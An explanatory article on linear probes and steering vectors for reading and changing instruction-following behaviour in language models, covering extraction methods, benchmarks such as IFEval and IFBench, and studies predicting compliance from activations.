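# Linear probes and steering vectors for instruction following in language models

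## What are probes, steering vectors and representation engineering?

Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading and changing the behaviour of a large language model through its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Its two main tools are linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict a property of the prompt or of the answer still to come. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations while the model generates text, to change the output. The model's weights, the parameters set by training, usually stay the same.

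Researchers are interested in instruction following because models often miss part of what a user asks for, and the failure shows only once the answer is written. If the activations already contain a sign of the failure, a developer could catch it early and perhaps correct it without retraining the model. Researchers call two prompts that differ in only one instruction a contrastive pair. An example is "List facts about Messi" and the same prompt with "answer in JSON" added (JSON is a strict text format that programs can parse).

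### From prompt to activations

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. It then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network transforms what has accumulated at the position itself. Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its result to it, so that if h_l is the activation that enters layer l at some position, then

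h_(l+1) = h_l + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream. According to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the stream starts as the embedded prompt, every layer adds to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector. To do this, the model takes the dot product of that vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a token's probability as proportional to the exponential of that product. The model then appends a token and repeats the process.

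Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last prompt token can combine information from the whole prompt. Most probes of instruction following read activations there. Steering changes the residual stream, which every later layer uses as input, so a change at layer 14, for example, can affect every layer after it.

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given "List facts about Messi, answer in JSON", it may well produce another exercise of the same kind, because such lines often appear in lists of exercises. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, which changes its weights but not its architecture. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) credits this training with recent gains in instruction following. Broad training data seems to matter. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that smaller, carefully selected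 training sets improved scores on knowledge and answer quality, but the full set remained better for following explicit instructions.

### Probes, directions and steering vectors

To build a probe for the JSON instruction, a researcher collects many requests like the one about Messi, half of them with the instruction and half without. She runs each through the model and saves the activation h at one layer, at the last prompt token. Then she fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

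p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for prompts with the instruction and near 0 for the rest. The dot product w · h is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on prompts outside its training data, the property is decodable.

Accuracy can overstate how well a probe works. If a model fulfils nine requests in ten, a classifier that always predicts success is right 90% of the time but has learned nothing. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Always predicting success scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

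A probe's success is also, on its own, only weak evidence that a model uses the information the probe finds. As Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, layers cannot add information about the input and can only rearrange what is there. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file as raw hexadecimal code, which contains at least as much information but which no human could use in time. Similarly, a text search could find the words "answer in JSON" in a prompt without a probe. A successful probe is evidence that the model has put that fact in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, but even untrained layers can make information easier to pick up this way. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

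Dividing w by its own length gives a direction, a unit vector that stands for the property. The dot product of an activation with this direction is a single number, roughly how much "JSON requested" the activation contains. A steering vector v goes the other way. During generation the researcher replaces h with

h' = h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. The simplest candidate for v is the activation for the Messi prompt with the instruction minus the activation without it. If the method works, adding v to the bare request "List facts about Messi" produces JSON although nobody asked for it. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) is an attempt to use such vectors on instructions.

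### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods all assume that a property corresponds to a direction. Elhage and colleagues put the idea in its current form in 2022, proposing that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers simply assume the hypothesis to justify probes or steering. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. Because the weak version covers only some features, it is almost impossible to refute and gives no assurance that any particular feature is linear.

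Park and colleagues' formulation is more useful here because it has three separable parts. In the JSON example, it would require that the differences between prompts with and without the instruction lie in a shared subspace, whatever the request is about; that a linear probe can measure the property; and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that these parts coincide under a suitable choice of inner product (the rule for measuring angles between vectors). But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model turns activations into token probabilities. Most probing and steering happens in the middle of the network, where being able to measure a property with a probe does not guarantee that adding a vector will change it.

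Whether a feature is linear also depends on how one defines it. Lee and colleagues cite a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for "black piece" versus "white piece" were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. So a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong description of the feature. The hypothesis also doesn't limit a model to one feature per entry in its activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly stored and linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

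The best-known exception concerns the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in calendar order around a circle. A single direction cannot represent this arrangement because the week repeats. Interventions on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B affected calendar sums, such as finding the day two days after Monday, which shows that the circle plays a part in the computation. The circle breaks the rule of one direction per feature but fits a looser kind of linearity because, as Engels and colleagues add, it still lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

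They also took the circle to be continuous, with times of day falling between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times in the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. They conclude that the model has seven separate states with little of meaning between them. Steering to a point halfway between two meaningful activations may therefore produce one that means nothing. An instruction that is either present or absent is an easier case because two values fit on a line, but adding only part of the vector may still produce an activation that never occurs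 in the model without steering.

### Presence, compliance and authority

A probe on the prompt "List facts about Messi, answer in JSON" may be trained to predict quite different things, and confusing them makes the literature easy to misread. The easiest is whether the prompt contains the JSON instruction. That label depends only on the prompt, so a high score is unsurprising.

Predicting whether the model will comply is harder because no answer exists yet at the last prompt token. The researcher must let the model generate one, check whether it parses as JSON, and use the result as the label for the earlier activation. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes of this type for success in general and compares them with a predictor that uses only the prompt's word count. Heo and colleagues have tried to predict compliance with instructions in particular. If a model gets JSON right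 95% of the time and exact word counts 40% of the time, a probe that has picked up only the type of instruction will look like a good predictor of compliance. To detect this, researchers can compare the probe with a metadata baseline, which is the score of a predictor that receives such surface facts and no activations.

Probes have also been used to study which instruction a model obeys when two conflict. For example, a company may demand JSON in the system prompt, the standing text placed before the user's message, while the user asks for plain prose. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that peaks at 0.97 on such conflicts, while a baseline using only metadata, or surface facts, scores about 0.80. The paper adds that an accurate direction is to be expected, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere.

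### Measuring instruction following

Labelling answers as compliant or non-compliant requires a reliable way to check them. Whether an answer follows the instruction "Write with a funny tone" is a matter of opinion, and human raters are slow and expensive. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) therefore used only instructions that a short program can verify. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 types of instruction, such as using JSON, avoiding certain words, writing a minimum number of words, using only lower case, and leaving out commas.

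IFEval produces four scores. The prompt-level score counts a prompt as a success only if the answer meets every instruction in it, and the instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. Both have a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes formatting asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") or the last line. This allows some correct answers that the strict version rejects, but also some wrong ones, for instance when removing a line brings an overlong text under its word limit. For GPT-4 in November 2023, the scores ranged from 76.9% to 85.4% on the same responses, so an "IFEval accuracy" can differ by more than eight points depending on which score is reported. Some papers, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, average all four. None of the scores assesses content, so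 a valid JSON list of false claims about Messi passes.

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on the test. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had overfit to it. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. These scores are from mid-2025 and don't show how models perform in late 2026.

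Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting on a small set of constraints. The gap alone does not prove this, because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Their training experiments give better evidence. A model trained on sentence limits and similar constraints did consistently worse on IFEval when the numbers used in training fell outside the test's range than when they came from that range. Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints, old and new, raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Overfitting also matters for probes, because a direction that predicts success on IFEval's 25 constraint types may reflect familiarity with those types more than a general tendency to follow instructions.

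### History

Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016 for image classifiers, comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Researchers later applied probes to language models; *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that separates true from false statements best in the middle layers of models such as Llama-3-8B. Researchers also developed methods for changing activations alongside those for reading them. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find, for each sentence, a vector that makes the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 produce it. The method recovered sentences nearly perfectly from the middle layers but poorly from either end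 of the network. They also subtracted the average vector of negative restaurant reviews from that of positive ones, and flipped the sentiment of new sentences by adding the difference. Adding it at higher strengths often made the output repetitive, as in "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter".

In 2023, Turner and colleagues made steering vectors without optimisation, a practice they called activation engineering. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the residual stream, and the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed the broader name in *Representation Engineering* and divided the field into reading and control. They studied whole patterns of activation rather than single neurons or circuits, and included instruction following among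 their examples of functions that one might extract by contrasting prompts. The field grew fast. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the preceding year. They prefer "representation engineering" to "activation steering" because some methods use a direction to modify the weights. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, keep Zou's division into reading and control, and warn that where features are not close to linear, changing one property may unintentionally alter others.

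## How is a direction extracted and applied?

Most methods follow the same steps. A researcher builds contrastive pairs, runs them through the model, and saves the activations at one layer and one token position. She then combines these activations into a direction, adds some multiple of it to the activations on new prompts, and checks the generated text. Papers usually present the combining step as their new method, but the choices in the other steps can matter just as much.

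### Building contrastive pairs

A steering vector captures everything that differs consistently between the two sides of the pairs, including differences the researcher didn't intend. If every prompt with the JSON instruction were about football and the others weren't, the vector would also encode football. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* therefore adds the same instruction to many different requests and pairs each result with the bare request. Averaging the differences over enough requests cancels out the content specific to each request and keeps the part about JSON. The difference in length doesn't cancel out, because the prompt with the instruction is always longer.

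Behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, have no instruction to delete from a prompt, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Both prompts in a pair contain the whole question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. This isolates the choice closely, but if A always stood for the behaviour, the vector would partly represent the letter itself, so Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the options. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs per behaviour to reduce noise, whereas Turner and colleagues had used one pair.

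For a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues used a template to prompt the model to consider "the amount of truthfulness" in a statement, ending the template where the model would give its verdict. For a function, meaning something the model does, they presented the same request and response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. With very small samples, a few runs did much worse because the examples happened to share a superficial feature, which the method picked up instead.

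No prompt format is established as the best. Wehner and colleagues cite a comparison by Braun and colleagues in which none of seven prompt types clearly outperformed the others.

### Choosing a token and a layer

Researchers usually read the activations for an instruction at the last prompt token. Panickssery and colleagues read them at the answer letter, the only token that differs between the two prompts in a pair. For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues read them at every token of the response, reasoning that a model must remain honest (or dishonest) with each new word.

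The layer is harder to choose in advance. A single run of the model yields activations at every layer, so getting a vector for each one takes little compute, and most researchers then test them one by one. Panickssery and colleagues swept all layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat, adding and subtracting each layer's vector and measuring the change on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. For all seven behaviours, the effect peaked at about layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar sweep for refusal that includes the 70B model.

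Plots of the activations give an earlier hint. In the 7B model, the activations for refusing and complying answers overlapped at layer 9 and separated suddenly at layer 10. The activations could always be separated by answer letter (A or B), so a researcher who doesn't check what two clusters represent could easily end up steering towards a letter instead of towards refusal or compliance.

Steering at a layer where it has a strong effect may also degrade the text. *Improving Instruction-Following* therefore combines its sweep over layers with a check on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and applies no steering where no layer improves on the unsteered model. It also includes a quick test of which tokens a vector promotes, which multiplies the vector by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. In Phi-3 Mini, the JSON vector from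 layer 18 promoted an opening bracket and brace and the word "json". The vector for "answer in Urdu" promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it contained associations with the language as well as the instruction to use it.

### Six ways to extract a direction

To see how the formulas differ, suppose activations had only two entries and a researcher ran two requests, each with and without the JSON instruction. The activations are (0,2) and (1,1) without the instruction, and (4,6) and (3,5) with it.

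The simplest method is the difference in means. With h⁺ for an activation with the instruction, h⁻ for its partner without it, and N pairs,

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

The differences here are (4,4) and (2,4), so v = (3,4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Panickssery and colleagues apply this formula to their answer letters in their method, contrastive activation addition. The method takes under five minutes on one GPU for a 7B model. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared ways of turning two sets of activations into a direction, and the difference in means did best in six of them.

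Zou and colleagues' method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), takes its name from brain scanning. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For functions, the points are the paired differences with every second sign flipped:

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ), v = the unit vector that maximises Σ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²,

where d̄ is the average of the dᵢ. The flipping looks odd but is essential. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for variation, and the average difference is exactly what the researcher wants to find. In the example, (4,4) and (2,4) vary only in their first entry, so without flipping the method would return (1,0). After flipping, the points are (−4,−4) and (2,4), which differ by (6,8), and the method returns (0.6, 0.8) again. On real data the two methods need not agree. For concepts, Zou and colleagues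 used differences between pairs of examples without labelling which contained more of the concept. The result can then point either way along its line, so they used a few labelled examples to decide which end is "more truthful".

A third option is to train a linear probe and reuse its weights:

v = w / ‖w‖.

In the example, the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups has the direction (0.71, 0.71), about 8 degrees from the mean difference. Both directions separate the groups perfectly, but the probe's direction depends only on the points nearest the boundary. A probe's weights also show only which way to move an activation, not how far.

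Steering can also target smaller parts of the network. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own result to the residual stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes shifts to individual heads:

attention output = Σₖ Qₖ (aₖ + α σₖ θₖ).

Here aₖ is the output of head k, Qₖ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, θₖ is the head's direction, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. To choose the heads, the researchers trained one probe per head in LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers shifted the outputs of only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For θₖ they tried both the probe weights and the difference in means, and kept the difference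 in means because it steered better. Since the added term is the same for every input, it can be stored in the model's bias terms, where it adds almost no computation.

The remaining two methods don't start from a comparison of averages. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features out of a very large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ,

where b is a constant vector, most of the zⱼ are zero, and each dⱼ, the decoder direction, is the vector that feature j contributes. The steering vector is v = dⱼ / ‖dⱼ‖ for a feature that seems to match the property. One can also raise zⱼ and replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, but the reconstruction is never exact and its errors enter the model too. The main difficulty is finding the feature. The training is unsupervised, so an engineer looking for honesty may find that the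 dictionary has no entry for it. And, according to work that Wehner and colleagues cite, the texts on which a feature is active don't always predict what it does when someone turns it up.

Finally, a researcher can skip reading altogether and search for a vector that produces the right output. She collects prompts x with desired answers y, freezes the model's weights, and uses gradient descent to find

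v = argmin Σ −log P(y | x, with v added to the activations).

Subramani and colleagues found vectors for single sentences by a search of this kind, but a vector fitted to one sentence doesn't carry over to others. Later methods train a single vector on many examples. Bi-directional preference optimisation, for instance, looks for a vector that makes desired answers more likely and undesired ones less likely when added, and does the reverse when subtracted. Another variant penalises changes to the model's other predictions. Several papers that propose trained vectors report that these beat vectors from contrastive pairs, but Wehner and colleagues point out that papers proposing contrastive pairs seldom ran the comparison. They found two comparisons by researchers who weren't proposing a method of their own, in which contrastive pairs did better for sentiment and trained vectors did better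 for concrete topics.

### Adding a fixed amount or moving to a target

The simplest way to apply a direction is to add the same multiple of it every time, h' = h + αv. For example, a new activation (2,1), from a prompt without the instruction, has a projection onto the direction of v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Adding the full mean difference, with α = 5, moves the activation to (5,5) and raises its projection to 7.0.

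*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. Adding the same vector to the activation (4,6), which already has the instruction and a projection of 7.2, gives (7,10), with a projection of 12.2. This is nearly twice the average of 6.5 for activations with the instruction.

Clamping avoids the problem by moving every activation to the same target T:

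h' = h + (T − v · h) v.

The formula works only if v has length 1. With T = 6.5, clamping shifts the activation (2,1) by 4.5 to (4.7, 4.6). The activation (4,6) is 0.7 past the target, so clamping moves it back by that amount. *Improving Instruction-Following* uses clamping for format instructions and recalculates the shift at every token. However, its target comes from the last prompt token, and the same value may not be normal in the middle of an answer. The researchers instead tried a range of fixed strengths for length instructions, since length is a matter of degree. For instructions to include or avoid a word, they started from the clamped value and searched nearby values.

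Setting T to zero gives a third operation, which removes the direction:

h' = h − (v · h) v.

Removing the direction turns (2,1) into (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero. Zero isn't necessarily the neutral value. The two activations without the instruction have an average projection of 1.5, so removing the direction takes the model below its usual projection for a request that never mentions JSON. Replacing each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − vvᵀW makes the removal permanent, because the new matrices' outputs have no component along v.

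Zou and colleagues also tried a conditional version, h' = h + sign(v · h) v, which adds v when the activation already has a positive component along v and subtracts it when that component is negative. Their strongest variant computed a new vector for each input. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and added the difference between the resulting activations. This more than triples the computation.

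### Where to add it, and how much

Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt. *Improving Instruction-Following* reports adding its vector at all positions, because models tend to drift from instructions as an answer gets longer. Wehner and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that steering at every step works better than steering only at the first token, because the effect of steering once fades. They also conclude that steering once does less harm to the text.

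Both papers steer at one layer. Many researchers assume that steering at several layers has more effect and does more damage, but Wehner and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this. Steering at one layer also affects later layers, so after a change at layer 10, a vector computed for layer 14 in the unsteered model may no longer fit. Zou and colleagues dealt with this by starting at the earliest layer and recomputing each later vector after the previous change.

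There is no theory for choosing the strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried larger multipliers and found that both GPT-4 and human readers rated the text as worse, so they restricted the range. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, the combined score for true and informative answers rose with strength and then fell. The researchers chose α = 15, which by their formula moves a head's output by 15 standard deviations. That is far outside the head's normal range, although the method changes only 48 heads. Strengths are hard to compare across papers because α may multiply a unit vector, a raw mean difference or a standard deviation.

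### Checking the text

A steered model can satisfy the test and still produce useless text. For example, a model steered to mention cats could answer every question with "cat cat cat". Similarly, a model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false, so *Inference-Time Intervention* multiplies the score for truth by a score for informativeness. *Improving Instruction-Following* checks format with IFEval's programs and measures quality separately. For each request, GPT-4o writes five yes/no questions about what a good answer should contain, without seeing the instruction, and then answers them for the steered text. The quality score is the share of yes answers.

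The other basic safeguard is to choose the layer and strength using different prompts from those in the final test. Trying dozens of combinations and reporting the best test score makes any method look better than it would be in use. Steering in a random direction is also a useful control. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, the best random direction scored 31.2%, against 30.5% for the unsteered model, so steering in an arbitrary direction did not explain the gains from the chosen directions.

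### Which activations should the vector come from?

Most papers treat the choice of source text as a detail of the set-up. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) tests this choice by keeping the intervention fixed at h + αv and changing only which activations go into the vector.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20 targets: mentioning one of 11 everyday things such as cats or coffee, writing in one of seven styles, refusing every request, and giving nonsensical answers. Each vector came from 16 source prompts. The researchers then steered each model as it answered general questions unrelated to the target, such as "What is a good way to begin the day?". Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct graded the answers, counting one as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

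The source text could be a prompt that asks for the behaviour, the prompt together with an answer that shows it, or the answer alone. From each text, they took either the activation at the last token or the average activation over all tokens. They built vectors in up to five ways, including difference in means, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features, and searched over layers and strengths for each. The success rates below are averages over these methods and the four kinds of target.

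| Source text | Activation used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
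| Answer only | Average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Steering vectors worked worst when they were extracted from texts that showed the behaviour without the request for it, and best on average when they were extracted from prompts that contained no example of it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, and that activations recorded after the behaviour has appeared mostly reflect the text already written. They call the state just before the behaviour an execution boundary.

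The ranking depends on the extraction method more than the averages suggest. In Ye and colleagues' breakdown for Gemma, difference in means gave 0.767 for the last token of the prompt (the execution boundary) and 0.786 for the average over prompt and answer. The execution boundary's lead in the Gemma column comes from sparse-autoencoder features and from principal components without a contrast. Answers alone still scored low with difference in means (0.324 for the average over tokens). When the researchers averaged the prompt activations without subtracting anything, the last-token score was 0.206, compared with 0.767 for difference in means.

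Ye and colleagues then built prompts that end just before the target word. For the target "dog", one prompt contains an instruction to write about dogs, three example answers that mention dogs, and a new answer that breaks off after "I feel less stressed with my". Vectors from the last token of these prompts succeeded in 38.9% of cases on Llama, 64.0% on Qwen and 62.5% on Gemma, better than any source in the table. Vectors from prompts with the examples but no instruction succeeded in only 16.0% to 28.1% of cases.

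These scores are inflated because they are the best over all the layers and strengths the researchers tried. When the researchers chose layers and strengths on separate questions, the boundary prompts still beat the average over answers alone by 25 percentage points on Llama, 41 on Qwen and 32 on Gemma. The absolute scores are less reliable because they depend on the judge. When Gemma-3-27B judged the same outputs, Llama's score for answers alone rose from 0.119 to 0.589. Under this judge, boundary prompts with an instruction still scored higher than answers alone on every model, but by a much smaller ratio.

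Averaging over prompt and answer works even though the boundary matters so much. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that many tokens inside the answer are boundaries too, since a model halfway through a cheerful answer is also about to write more cheerful text. They first tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, where nothing remains to be done once the answer is there. On these tasks, vectors from completed answers were far weaker than vectors from just before the answer. In a second test, they removed the component along a boundary direction from the prompt-and-answer vectors. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama. The removed component accounted for much of the steering effect, although what remained still steered to some extent.

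The finding seems to conflict with contrastive activation addition, which reads activations at the answer letter. But Ye and colleagues used full answers rather than single letters, and Wehner and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found no clear difference between reading at the end of the question and at the answer token. The best position to read from is still unclear for multiple-choice pairs.

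Even at the boundary, the activation contains much that has nothing to do with the target. Part of it reflects the question, the chat format and the half-finished sentence. Ye and colleagues isolated this part by running only the end of the prompt, here the last question and "I feel less stressed with my", without the instruction and the examples about dogs. On Gemma and Qwen, the resulting activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the one from the full prompt (1 would mean the same direction), and on Llama 0.55. Their remedy, tail subtraction, is to take the difference for each prompt,

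dᵢ = h(full promptᵢ) − h(end of promptᵢ),

and then average the differences or take their principal component. With averaging, success rose from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen, compared with subtracting the activations of separate neutral prompts. With principal components the gains were between 9 and 12 points.

Ye and colleagues write that Gemma and Qwen gain most because their activations are most similar to those at the end of the prompt. Their results don't support this explanation, since with averaging Qwen has the highest similarity but the smallest gain. The improvement on Gemma is also smaller than it looks, because an ordinary difference in means computed from plain prompts had already reached 0.767 in the first experiment.

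Tail subtraction is not very new for instructions, because the standard recipe for instruction vectors already follows both of Ye and colleagues' recommendations. Subtracting the activation for "List facts about Messi" from the one for "List facts about Messi, answer in JSON" compares two prompts that share the same request and differ only in the text that asks for the behaviour. *Improving Instruction-Following* also takes both activations at the last prompt token. Ye and colleagues' 20 targets included no output format like JSON, however, so their results don't confirm the benefit for format instructions.

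## Can a probe predict whether an instruction will be followed?

A probe can easily detect whether a prompt contains an instruction. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral and Llama chat models questions on maths, common sense and general knowledge, with and without a 15-token sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. A linear classifier could separate the two sets of prompts using the activations at the last prompt token. Its accuracy rose to 100% more sharply through the layers than that of classifiers for scientific fields such as physics and computer science. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the sentence narrows the range of likely answers, since many of them then open with a phrase like "Let's analyze each option". But the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that the models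 then reasoned step by step.

How clearly the activations represent an instruction may still be related to whether the model follows it. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tests this on world action models, which predict how a scene will change and choose actions in it. The researchers trained probes to pick out the object that an instruction refers to, using activations from the first video frame. Two versions of a model then each attempted 36 instructions, 20 times per instruction. The average probe score was 0.514 for the original model and 0.659 for a version with extra training on instructions. Within each version, the model succeeded more often on instructions with higher probe scores. This is only a correlation, and some objects may be easier both to recognise and to handle.

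### Heo and colleagues' experiment

*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to predict compliance in language models. It divides each request into an instruction and a task, which is the rest of the request. In IFEval, each type of instruction has its own set of about 20 tasks, so a probe trained to predict compliance could learn to recognise the tasks instead. Heo and colleagues therefore built IFEval-simple, which combines five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks. The instructions are to include certain words, avoid certain words, use a word a minimum number of times, add placeholders in square brackets, or end with a given sentence. They vary in difficulty. In a software engineer's résumé, for example, using "qualifications" twice is easier than avoiding the words "resume", "software", "engineer" and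 "experience".

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct. Each model wrote answers by always choosing the most probable next token, and IFEval's programs checked whether the answers followed the instructions. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether an answer would pass this check, using activations at the last prompt token, halfway through the answer, and at the answer's last token. They did this at three layers, which they call early, middle and last, although the "early" layer is layer 14 or 16, close to the middle of the network.

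The probes were trained on 70 of the 100 tasks and tested on the other 30 to see whether they worked on new tasks. In the early layer, AUROC at the last prompt token ranged from 0.74 for Mistral to 0.88 for Phi-3. It fell to between 0.54 and 0.58 halfway through the answer, then rose to between 0.72 and 0.86 at the end. The choice of layer made little difference for the Llama and Mistral models, but Phi-3's AUROC at the last prompt token dropped from 0.88 in the early layer to 0.65 in the last layer.

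Heo and colleagues conclude that models may already "know" whether they will comply before they start writing. The probe scores at the end of the answer don't fit this interpretation very well. By then the text shows whether the model complied, so one might expect a probe for compliance to do better than before the first word. In the early layer, it did slightly worse in all four models. A probe that relied on something constant throughout, such as the type of instruction, would produce similar scores at both ends. That wouldn't explain the low scores halfway through, which Heo and colleagues attribute to activations there being mostly about the next token.

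### How much does the type of instruction explain?

Suppose a model gets 100 prompts asking for JSON and complies with 90, and 100 prompts asking for an exact word count and complies with 30. A predictor given only the instruction type would rate every JSON prompt as more likely to be followed than any word-count prompt, but it couldn't tell one JSON prompt from another.

There are 120 successes and 80 failures, which make 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, the success is a JSON prompt and the failure a word-count prompt, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 30 × 10 = 300 pairs it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong. The remaining 3,000 pairs contain two prompts of the same type. The predictor gives these the same score, and AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking:

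AUROC = (6,300 + ½ × 3,000) / 9,600 = 0.81.

So a predictor can reach 0.81 without any information about how the model is processing a particular prompt.

IFEval-simple is just as unbalanced. Llama-2-7B used a word often enough in 86% of cases, included the required words in 79% and added enough placeholders in 76%. But it ended with the required sentence in only 24% of cases and avoided the forbidden words in 19%. The other models show a similar split, except that Mistral added enough placeholders only about half the time.

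This imbalance affects the probes' scores only if the researchers pooled the five types, which they seem to have done. They split the data by task, so both the training and test data contain all five types, and they report a single score for each model. Unlike a later study of conflicting system and user instructions, they didn't compare the probes with a metadata baseline. But their appendix gives the success rate for each type, which is enough to calculate how well the type alone predicts success.

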